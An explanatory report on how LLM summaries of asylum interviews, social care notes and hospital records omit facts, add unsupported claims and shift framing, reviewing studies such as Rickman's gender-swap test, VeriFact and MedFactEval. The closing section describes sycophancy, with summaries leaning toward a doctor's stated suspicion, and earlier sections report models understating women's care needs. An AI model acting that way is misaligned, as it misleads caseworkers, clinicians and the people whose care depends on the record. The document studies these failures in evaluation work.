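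The routine quality check is a weak test of whether a caseworker used the interview transcript. Assessors check whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but someone who read only the summary can write a decision that appears to consider the interview. Illingworth reports from the ministers' letters that the check doesn't cover the summary. An assessor who compared the decision with the full transcript might catch an important omission, but would have no reason to trace it to the AI tool.

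Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. It found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. These figures don't show that the tools slowed anything down, because staff numbers, policy and the mix of cases also affect output. Most of the time between an interview and a decision is spent waiting, so a saving of 23 minutes would not noticeably change the average.

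### The applicant who never sees the summary

An asylum applicant can correct the record of her interview but not the AI summary, because the Home Office doesn't show her the summary or tell her that it exists. In an August 2026 letter quoted by Illingworth, Turley acknowledged that the department doesn't specifically tell applicants when it has used AI on their claims. It didn't tell interviewees during the pilot either.

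Not showing applicants the summary removes the easiest check on it, since the man in the invented example would spot the missing phone call immediately. Showing it to them would create work, because many would need a translation, some would dispute the wording of accurate sentences, and the Home Office would have to read their replies. But the summary is short, and applicants' lawyers could do much of this work. Data protection law gives people a general right to ask for information held about them, though an applicant who doesn't know about the summary is unlikely to ask for it.

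The Home Office refused to disclose the tool's prompts, and it released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out, according to Open Rights Group. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The department, quoted by Illingworth, says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records "retrospectively".

### The legal opinion of March 2026

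In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written before the rollout of the summary tool and the sampling, lawyers concluded that the Home Office was likely to be acting unlawfully by failing to follow the AI Playbook, the government's own guidance on using AI, and by not meeting its domestic and international obligations. They said it might be breaching data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. They also questioned whether it had met its duty to consider the effects on groups protected by equality law.

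Johari (2026) argues on a refugee law blog that the summary tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider, as well as organizing what the applicant said. Johari adds that this text is unattributed and that nothing shows the caseworker where it departs from the transcript. As evidence of such departures, Johari cites the 9% of summaries that specialists removed during the pilot, but no caseworker could have used those, so the 45 failures from 2026 are better evidence.

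The opinion also covers fairness to the applicant, including whether she should know about the summary and see it, and the risk that a caseworker overlooks evidence or gets a fact wrong. Older case law on ministers' briefings supports the argument about overlooked evidence, because under *Peko-Wallsend* an official fails to consider a material fact if the summary omits it. The Home Office will probably argue that its caseworkers also read the transcript. The case would then depend on what one caseworker actually read, which an applicant would struggle to prove.

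The argument from the Playbook seems less certain. English courts can hold a public body to its published policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it, but judges might regard the Playbook as advice to civil servants rather than a promise to applicants. A campaigning organization paid for the opinion, and the Home Office hasn't had to answer it in court. No court appears to have ruled on either tool by late October 2026. An applicant whose claim fails can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a judge looks at the evidence again. This gives some protection against a bad summary, but only if the applicant appeals, and after months of waiting.

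### Inspection and the promised evaluation

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who reports on the Home Office's work, is best placed to examine the tools. In October 2026, Open Rights Group asked the department to request an inspection, commission an independent audit, and suspend both tools in the meantime. The Home Office has no plans for an audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage.

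The inspector's most recent report on asylum decisions, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), found problems with quality at the Home Office before the summary tool's rollout. The inspection took place between June and December 2025. The Home Office wants at least 75% of interviews and decisions to reach one of the top two quality scores, and its main units had missed that target for over two years. Tuckett attributed the decline partly to managers who concentrated on the number of decisions, with little or no matching emphasis on quality. He also blamed rushed recruitment, shortened training and weak feedback. Inspectors found it hard to establish who was responsible for quality.

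These findings can support either side. The Home Office can point out that decisions were poor before it had a summary tool, so a tired caseworker's unaided reading is a low standard to beat. But the department's main safeguard is that caseworkers still read everything, which is least reliable where managers reward speed. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* notes that the department has also introduced time targets to speed up applications. A new recruit who falls behind on a target could catch up by reading a one-page summary instead of the 50-page transcript.

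Responding to another Open Rights Group report in October 2026, the Home Office said that trained specialists make asylum decisions, that it regularly evaluates the tools, and that it plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarized a Guardian article. The UA.News article gives no date for those results. The 2025 evaluation had recommended a full study after deployment to measure the tool's effects outside the pilot. To do that, the study would have to include claims that caseworkers decided using summaries that experts later failed.

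## Social care records and changes of wording between men and women

The asylum tool's critics worry mostly about facts that a summary leaves out. A summary can also make the same facts sound more or less serious, and may do so more for some people than for others. This could affect the help older people in England receive, because councils provide care according to need and learn about need largely from social workers' notes. These notes can span decades, and councils have begun to use LLMs to condense them. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tested whether models summarize a care note differently when it describes a man instead of a woman.

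### One note, two versions

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, drew on a London council's records on 3,046 older adults, written between 2010 and 2020. The texts were "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and excluded any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy. Rickman also excluded portraits that mentioned domestic violence, so the woman in the invented housing case would not have been in the sample.

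Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, made the second versions. It first reproduced each portrait with corrected spelling and punctuation, then rewrote the clean copy with the gender swapped. For example, Mrs Smith, an 87-year-old woman with reduced mobility, became Mr Smith, an 87-year-old man with reduced mobility. Rickman used software to count the sentences in both versions and the words in each sentence, and discarded pairs that didn't match. That left 617 pairs, 361 from notes about women and 256 from notes about men.

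The test relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness. A system is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had only that person's gender been different. LLMs involve some chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every possible summary *y* of a note,

P(*y* | the note, about a woman) = P(*y* | the note, about a man).

Even a fair model can summarize the two versions of a note differently, just as it can give two different summaries of the same note. A single pair therefore proves little, and the tester has to look for differences that recur across many pairs. Rickman ran both versions of every note through four models at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024. The other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, date from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

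Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment (how positive or negative the language is) using software that scores each sentence. Rickman also compared their use of individual words and of words on four themes (physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective language such as "dirty" or "rude"). The male and female versions of each note contained the themed words equally often, so any consistent gap between the summaries had to come from the model. Rickman stopped using one of the three sentiment tools because it scored the male and female versions of the *original notes* differently.

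A paired test can be run on records alone, without data on decisions. The Home Office could have run one on the transcripts from its asylum pilot, even though the pilot was too small to compare outcomes between groups of applicants.

### What the models wrote

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, while Gemma showed the most difference. Both sentiment tools scored Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, but the gaps were small (0.007 and 0.042, on scales from 0 to 1) and the tools' results otherwise barely agreed. The word counts are easier to interpret than these sentiment scores.

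| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,841 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Each gender had 3,702 Gemma summaries, so most summaries contained none of these three words, and the pattern is visible only across many summaries.

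The biggest difference was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Under a tight length limit, describing the document leaves less room for other details, which may partly explain why the summaries mentioned fewer of the women's conditions.

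The older models tended to include different facts for men and women. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but did not add this to the matching man's summary. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for statistical significance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care professional acts.

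### Two summaries that could both pass a fact check

In one matched pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same note was about a woman, Gemma described an 84-year-old living alone and wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

Both summaries can be true of one person, because someone with several illnesses, no paid carers and trouble walking can still wash and dress without help. A checker who compared each summary with the note could find every statement supported and give both a support rate of 100%. But her summary omits the complex history, the missing care package and the poor mobility, and his omits that he looks after himself.

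For the same reason, a paired test can't show which summary is better. Rickman concludes that the summaries understate women's needs, which fits most of the published examples. In one, a man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" became a woman's "subsequent health complications". But some of the men's summaries may overstate need, and in one pair the woman's summary is more informative, describing her as "a wheelchair user" where the man is "a disabled individual". To find out which summary is more faithful, someone has to check both against the original note, using a list of the facts that matter.

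Invented diagnoses don't explain the differences. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of roughly 1.6 million possible, where a term appeared in the summary but not in the note. The search covered only diagnoses, so it would not catch a summary that wrongly called someone independent.

The wording could matter a good deal under English law. Under the rules made under the Care Act 2014, eligibility for care depends partly on whether an impairment or illness leaves an adult *unable* to achieve at least two outcomes from a list, such as washing, eating and using local services, and whether this significantly affects their wellbeing. In another pair of summaries, Gemma produced "unable to access the community" for a man and "able to manage her daily activities" for the matching woman, despite her mobility and memory problems. A manager who sorts a waiting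 list from those summaries would probably put him ahead of her. The assessor who eventually meets her can correct the impression, but Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect this to remove the whole effect.

The study did not measure care decisions, and no care manager read the summaries, so nobody knows whether women would have waited longer or received fewer hours of help. The effect might be negligible. The notes were also much shorter than a full care record. Llama 3 did best on texts it had rewritten itself, and repeating the study with a different model doing the rewriting would show whether that helped it. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, it is unclear which models councils use.

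A later paper, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, concludes from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision. That is a fair conclusion, since two models of similar size and age treated the same notes so differently. But the paper also describes Gemma as softening women's symptoms into emotional sensitivity and anxiety, which Rickman's article does not report. Gemma used mental health words more often for men, and BART, not Gemma, favored "emotional" for women, by 33 uses to six.

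A model that passes a paired test may still summarize poorly. If it left every fall out of its summaries for both men and women, the test would find no difference between them.

### Findings that become rules

Changes of framing that affect everyone require a different comparison, between the summary and its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether summaries stated scientific results more broadly than the originals did. It covered 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs, with 4,300 based on abstracts from leading journals and 600 on full medical articles.

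The researchers counted three ways a summary could broaden a study's claims. It could turn a claim about the group measured into one about a whole category, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

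Overall, the odds of finding a broad claim were about twice as high in the LLMs' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. Results varied greatly between models, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Some summaries came from a plain request, and others from a prompt that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts whose summary contained a broad claim that the abstract lacked.

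| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made things worse for three of the four. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning the error may cause it, but they didn't test this. Lowering the randomness setting helped more.

They also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times higher in the LLM summaries. Odds are easily mistaken for probabilities, and the paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely". If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a broad claim (an invented figure), odds 4.85 times higher would mean that about 76% of the LLM summaries contained one, just under double.

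Some of the changes the researchers counted would mislead nobody. They counted any change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", without judging whether the broader claim was justified. In a care note, though, a change of tense can alter the meaning. If a social worker writes that a man "managed the stairs with one rail on the morning of the visit", and a summary shortens this to "manages the stairs", it presents an observation from one morning as a general ability.

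The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. They may not be better; several newer models in the study overgeneralized more than older ones.

### How often the tone changes

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured tone. On average, the summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. The team tested three small models, a medium-sized one, a large one and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

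The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* tested four models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change.

In that first version, under 1% of the interview summaries and between 1.6% and 4% of the review summaries switched from positive to negative or back. All the other changes in tone were to or from neutral, and more of them moved toward neutral than away from it. This resembles the complaint that Canada's official summary had turned blunt advice into balanced language.

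GPT-4o-mini's tone labels are open to doubt. One reviewer praises a tablet's apps and price, then lists its faults and ends by saying he is disappointed and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, so the pair counted as a change of tone, though many readers would have called both negative. The first version also has no human-written summaries for comparison.

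Readers may act on such changes. In a small experiment by the same team, people were more willing to buy a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, though the researchers had deliberately chosen examples with extreme changes.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these problems and found none that worked everywhere. In their first version, for example, making one model less likely to use negative words cut its changes of tone on product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that leaned too heavily on the beginning of the text from 7% to 18.4%.

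### When the tool writes the note

Rickman's models condensed notes that social workers had written, but many social workers now use a tool that writes the notes. It records a visit, transcribes the conversation and summarizes it in a standard template, as Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) describe in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?* In early 2025, 85 local authorities were using one such product, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

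The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, published *Scribe and prejudice?* on these tools in February 2026. According to a commentary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that advises on social care law, the researchers interviewed 39 people, including social workers and managers, at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Interviewees said the tools saved time, improved their work-life balance, gave them more time for direct work with people, and produced fuller records. The tools also helped some disabled staff do their jobs. According to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), practitioners also felt they could build better relationships, which seems plausible because they no longer had to type during difficult conversations.

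These are people's accounts of their own work, and 39 interviews can't establish how common each benefit is. Councils' own evaluations have focused on time saved, which is little evidence of whether the notes are accurate. The institute described councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. It also warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records, and found no agreement on when staff should use the tools.

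Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but they differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what human review involves, according to a report quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), an article about the study, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that unreviewed notes could have serious consequences and that the tools need regulation, testing and guidance.

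A social worker can check her note better than most people who read summaries can, because she was at the visit. If she reviews the draft that afternoon, she may well remember that the client mentioned a fall. But she can't detect the kind of difference that Rickman found. She sees the note about Mrs. Smith and never the version the tool would have written about Mr. Smith, so "able to manage despite her limitations" looks like a reasonable description of the visit.

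The LLM's note then becomes the record, and if the council deletes the recording, nobody can check the note against what the person said. Years later, another LLM may summarize the file for a manager, and a fact checker would compare that summary with notes written by an LLM. Rickman raised a similar concern, that any bias in these models could become part of official records.

Rickman published the code for the test, so a council could run it on its own notes. For a note-taking tool, swapping the gendered words in a transcript would test only the summarizing step. The tool also transcribes speech, and may do so more accurately for some voices than others, so the council would need recordings of the same conversation with a man and with a woman.

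## Summaries of hospital records and discharge notes

A hospital patient's file can grow as much in a week as a social care file does over years, because every doctor, nurse and therapist who sees the patient writes notes. Somebody then has to condense those notes for whoever treats the patient next. Hospitals have begun to use LLMs for this, and doctors have compared the LLMs' summaries with their own.

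### Where clinicians meet a summary

A chart overview condenses a patient's past records for a doctor who is about to see her, often for the first time. A hospital-course narrative tells the story of one stay, from admission to going home. It is the main part of the discharge summary, which the hospital sends to the patient's family doctor or nursing home. Emergency doctors also write short handoff notes for the ward that takes over. (Some clinics use LLMs to sort patients' messages and draft replies as well.)

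Some of these readers can check a summary better than others. The hospital doctor who signs a discharge summary has usually treated the patient and may remember something the draft left out. The family doctor saw none of the hospital stay and mostly has to trust the letter. A doctor reading a chart overview before a first visit is in the same position as the second officer in the invented housing case, who had only the twelve sentences to go on.

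Some hospitals have built their own tools. Doctors at Stanford used one called MedAgentBrief from August 2025 until April 2026, when the hospital switched it off because its record software supplier was about to introduce a similar one, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). A Dutch academic hospital already had a summarizer built into its record system in April 2025. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, lets clinicians use two general chat tools for patient care, and in 2026 it was piloting software that drafts clinical notes. Summarizers that come with the record software are much easier to adopt than ones a hospital builds itself, so more hospitals may end up using tools their own doctors haven't tested. The Stanford team plans to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' products.

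### Doctors' summaries against models' summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes on that stay. Twenty-two senior doctors then rated the model's narratives and those written by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. Some of the raters were family doctors and nursing-home doctors, who normally receive these summaries. Two hospital doctors also checked each narrative for errors against the original notes.

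| Errors per narrative | LLM | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Unsupported statements | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The raters gave the model's narratives and the doctors' similar scores for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5) and had no clear preference. They found the model's narratives more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The model made 60% more errors than the doctors, mostly because it left out twice as much.

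The doctors made slightly more unsupported statements than the model, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of the doctors' unsupported statements were probably true. A doctor can write down something she learned at the bedside that was missing from the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will count it as an error.

The reviewers also scored how much harm each error could do, from 0 to 7. The model's errors and the doctors' errors had nearly the same average score (1.35 and 1.34). The model's narratives as a whole scored higher for potential harm than the doctors' (0.84 against 0.36), probably because they contained more errors. Both narrative averages are below 1, the score for mild and passing distress. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by the doctors, scored 4 or more, which means they could have caused permanent harm. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

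Williams and colleagues studied short hospital stays and excluded patients whose notes exceeded about 23,000 words, so their results may not apply to a patient who spent two months in intensive care.

A similar test in the Netherlands used a tool already in the hospital's record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which was the doctor's and which was the LLM's. The LLM's summaries were again less complete, more concise, and about as correct. Both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the LLM's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the LLM's summaries, about 3%. Total scores were the same for the two groups, so a hospital that looked only at the totals would have missed the gap in trust.

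*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found a different result on completeness. At NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors spent ten minutes on a patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each of two narratives, one written by an LLM and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They judged the LLM narratives more complete but found more unsupported statements in them.

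A doctor had just edited the texts containing those unsupported statements, with the chart fresh in her mind. Three minutes is short, but doctors are busy on discharge days too. Small and colleagues took the lighter editing as a sign of higher quality. This is only partly convincing, because editors can't fix omissions they don't notice. A short, fluent draft with an important gap may get fewer edits than a clumsy one that covers everything.

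LLM summaries seem to compare best with doctors' summaries when the doctor hasn't had time to read the record. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded study from 2026, compared one-line summaries of patients' histories written by an LLM and by doctors. Reviewers rated the LLM's higher for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness, but felt the doctors' had more nuance. The LLM's summaries were equally good however many notes the patient had, whereas an emergency doctor has to skim a long chart. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, tested LLM-written versions of the notes that emergency doctors hand to the ward. Doctors write these notes after examining the patient, and theirs scored higher than the LLM's on every measure, including patient safety (4.50 against 4.06 out of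 5). The two studies also used different generations of models, so the kind of task may explain only part of the difference in results.

A summary's usefulness also depends on its design. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system built on a fixed list of things a doctor needs to know about a patient with heart failure. An LLM looks for each item in the record, and key details are linked to the notes they came from. In a small pilot, doctors who had these overviews often reviewed charts faster and no less accurately. Like any template, the list is of little help when the patient's main problem is currently something other than heart failure.

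### A summarizer in live use at Stanford

Most of these studies used old records, so no patient's care depended on the result. Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, from 1 August to 11 October 2025, involved current patients on a 24-bed unit and the 11 doctors who worked there.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how MedAgentBrief builds a summary in steps. An LLM drafts a summary from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other notes in date order, adds whatever seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes don't support. The pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night the software wrote a new summary for every patient on the unit, and in the morning the doctors received the summaries by secure email, with a feedback form. The doctors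 were free to ignore the summaries.

The doctors used the AI's text in 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. They sent feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and unsupported statements in two. They judged that 88 could have done no harm if nobody had edited them, 11 could have done mild harm and one moderate harm. (Stanford's news article gives 21 for mild harm, which can't be right, since the total would be 110.)

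In the moderate case, the summary correctly reported that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor reading it would probably have assumed that the original infection still needed treating. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so here too experts disagreed about how serious the omission was.

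The reported error rates are probably too low. Doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, and they may have rejected some of the latter because they were poor. Screening had a similar effect in the Home Office's pilot. The Stanford doctors also reported only the errors they happened to notice. Williams and colleagues' reviewers, who searched the full notes for errors, found 1.75 omissions per narrative, while the Stanford doctors reported omissions in only a quarter of theirs. Stanford's newer model and better process must explain part of the difference, but measuring how much would require searching the Stanford summaries in the same way.

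The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but in the record system's logs the typical time fell only from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a drop small enough to be chance. Two of the seven doctors with earlier data took longer than before. Even if the 2.9-minute saving was real, it adds up to about 11 hours over the whole pilot, or one hour per doctor. The researchers think that correcting a draft felt like less effort than writing one. That would also explain why the doctors' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although there was no comparison group and only ten doctors answered both surveys.

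This makes the Home Office's figure of 23 minutes seem less reliable, since its caseworkers also timed themselves. If revising a draft feels easy, a doctor may be checking it less closely than she would check her own memory. In experiments on drafted replies to patients, clinicians missed errors.

April Liang, a Stanford hospital doctor and one of the study's researchers, found the tool most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home. One summary highlighted a patient's anemia, which had little to do with the admission but was something the family doctor needed to know about. Liang might have left it out of a summary she wrote alone.

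### Checking a summary one claim at a time

Checking a one-page summary against a whole chart takes too long to do routinely, so researchers have looked for ways to divide up the work. Asgari and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, had clinicians label LLM-written notes of medical consultations sentence by sentence. Some of the team worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI note-taking tool. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out the content of 1,712 (3.45%). The clinicians rated 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

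The percentages make omissions and unsupported sentences look closer in number than they are, because the omission rate is a share of the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. There were nine omissions for each unsupported sentence. Major omissions numbered 286, about three for every five notes, and major unsupported sentences numbered 84, about one for every five. These figures combine 18 versions of the instructions and process, some of which performed worse than others. They also describe notes of single conversations, and a hospital stay involves many more documents.

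*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites rates of unsupported content ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analyzed the risk to patients.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the check for unsupported statements. Their system, also called VeriFact, works in four steps.

1. An LLM splits the summary into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" (a lung disease).
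2. An LLM splits the patient's notes into single facts in the same way, and the software stores each with its date and the type of note it came from.
3. For each claim, the software searches the stored facts for the most relevant ones, by wording and by meaning.
4. An LLM reads the claim beside those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

In one example, an LLM had summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found 30 claims in the summary and judged 27 of them supported. One of the other three claims was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. The nurses' notes showed that they had done it for a procedure and taken the tube out soon afterwards. A doctor who later read the summary would have thought he had been sicker than he was. VeriFact found no mention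 of vomiting in the notes, so it marked a claim about vomiting as not addressed, though the claim could still be true.

To test the system, Chung and colleagues extracted 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients in a public set of intensive care records. Doctors wrote half of the summaries and an LLM wrote the other half. Three clinicians labeled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need over an hour to check the 30 claims about the man with the infected bile duct.

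The clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5% of statements, and VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7%. These figures don't quite show that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician, as the paper suggests, because they measure different things. If each clinician is right 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two of them will agree on about 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4%, of statements, plus a tiny amount for making the same mistake. Each would match a perfect reference standard 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact. The i.AI comparison between Consult and its reviewers had a related problem. It is still impressive that a program can do about as well as a doctor on a task that takes the doctor an hour.

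Agreement was also far lower on the claims that matter most. When at least one clinician had called a claim in an LLM-written summary unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed about it only 34% of the time. If one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the figure suggests that all three seldom called the same claim unsupported. Most of the high overall agreement comes from statements that are obviously fine.

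VeriFact only compares a summary with the record, so it will approve an old mistake that staff have copied from note to note. In these tests, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the machine-written summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims, so it may have had trouble detecting errors from its own misreading of the record.

### Why a claim checker can't see an omission

VeriFact starts from the sentences in the summary. A fact that isn't there produces no claim, so the software never searches for it.

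The summary of the man with the infected bile duct ends with the doctors' plan to repeat the procedure in four weeks. They had put a stent in the duct, and a forgotten stent can block and cause another infection. If the LLM had left out the plan, 26 of the summary's 29 claims would have been supported, and its support rate would have fallen from 90% to 89.7%. Leaving out the false claim about the breathing tube as well would have raised the rate to 92.9%. A developer who used the support rate alone to improve a summarizer would therefore tend to get shorter, more cautious summaries that leave more out.

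Software could run the check in reverse by splitting the record into facts and looking for each one in the summary, but somebody would have to decide which facts the summary should include. A hospital stay produces thousands of facts, and most don't belong in a discharge letter.

In MedFactEval, a method developed by Grolleau and colleagues, a senior doctor reads the discharge summary that a colleague wrote at the time and lists three facts that no good summary may omit, such as a new diagnosis, an important change in treatment or a follow-up appointment. An LLM can suggest facts, which the doctor may edit or discard. Ten LLMs then each judge whether a machine-written summary contains each fact, and the majority decides. The LLMs also check for statements that contradict the facts.

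The researchers tested the LLM jury on summaries for 30 patients, with 90 facts in all. Seven doctors judged the same summaries, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and is 100% when two raters always agree. The jury scored 81%, while a single doctor compared with the other six scored 67% on average. On summaries from a second model, the jury scored 75%, about the same as a doctor.

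GPT-4o, asked once for a complete summary, included 48% of the essential facts, meaning those that senior doctors thought no summary should omit. With MedAgentBrief's step-by-step process, it included 65%. The systems the researchers tested contradicted an essential fact in 10% to 25% of cases. In one case, a patient had switched from one blood thinner to another, but the summary described the second drug as if the patient were starting treatment for the first time. A claim checker might well have passed that sentence, since the patient did start the drug.

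MedFactEval can't detect the omission of any fact that isn't among the three, as the paper acknowledges. The list also comes from a doctor's discharge summary, so it is unlikely to include anything that doctor left out. MedFactEval could therefore miss the omission of a fact like the anemia that Liang hadn't known about. Choosing the three facts from the full notes would take more of the senior doctors' time but would probably make a better list. The test covered only 30 patients from one hospital, but other hospitals could repeat it with little work because each case needs only three facts.

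Doctors can instead rate the whole summary on a standard form. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces PDSQI-9, a form for summaries that draw on many notes, adapted from an older one for judging notes that clinicians write themselves. Its nine items cover whether the summary cites its sources and is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and free of stigmatizing language. Seven doctors tried it on 779 summaries of real records, and their scores agreed closely.

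The items in PDSQI-9 separate problems that a single quality score combines. "Thorough" covers omissions, "accurate" covers false statements, and the item on stigmatizing language covers some framing, such as a note that a patient "claims" to be in pain. A hospital that adopts PDSQI-9 would have to decide whether a low score for thoroughness should make a summary fail. At the Home Office, a low score for relevance can't. The scores also depend on how much of the record the raters have read. Seven doctors can give a summary the same high score for thoroughness because none of them opened the note with the missing fact. A rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't identify what is missing, so the developer has to ask the rater.

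### Accurate summaries that point to the wrong diagnosis

In a 2024 commentary in *JAMA*, Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that accuracy isn't enough. An LLM can write several summaries of one chart that differ in what they include, emphasize or put first, and which one a doctor reads may affect her reasoning. They also worried about sycophancy, LLMs' tendency to tailor answers to what the user seems to expect. If a doctor asks for a summary and mentions that she suspects a heart attack, the summary may lean toward that diagnosis.

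In an invented example, a woman of 70 arrives short of breath. Her chart shows heart failure, swollen ankles, a cough, and a grandson with a chest infection. One summary begins, "70-year-old with heart failure and increasing ankle swelling, now short of breath." Another begins, "70-year-old with a cough and recent exposure to a chest infection, now short of breath." Both are true, and VeriFact would mark every claim in them as supported. But the first makes a doctor think of fluid on the lungs and the second of pneumonia, and the two need different treatment.

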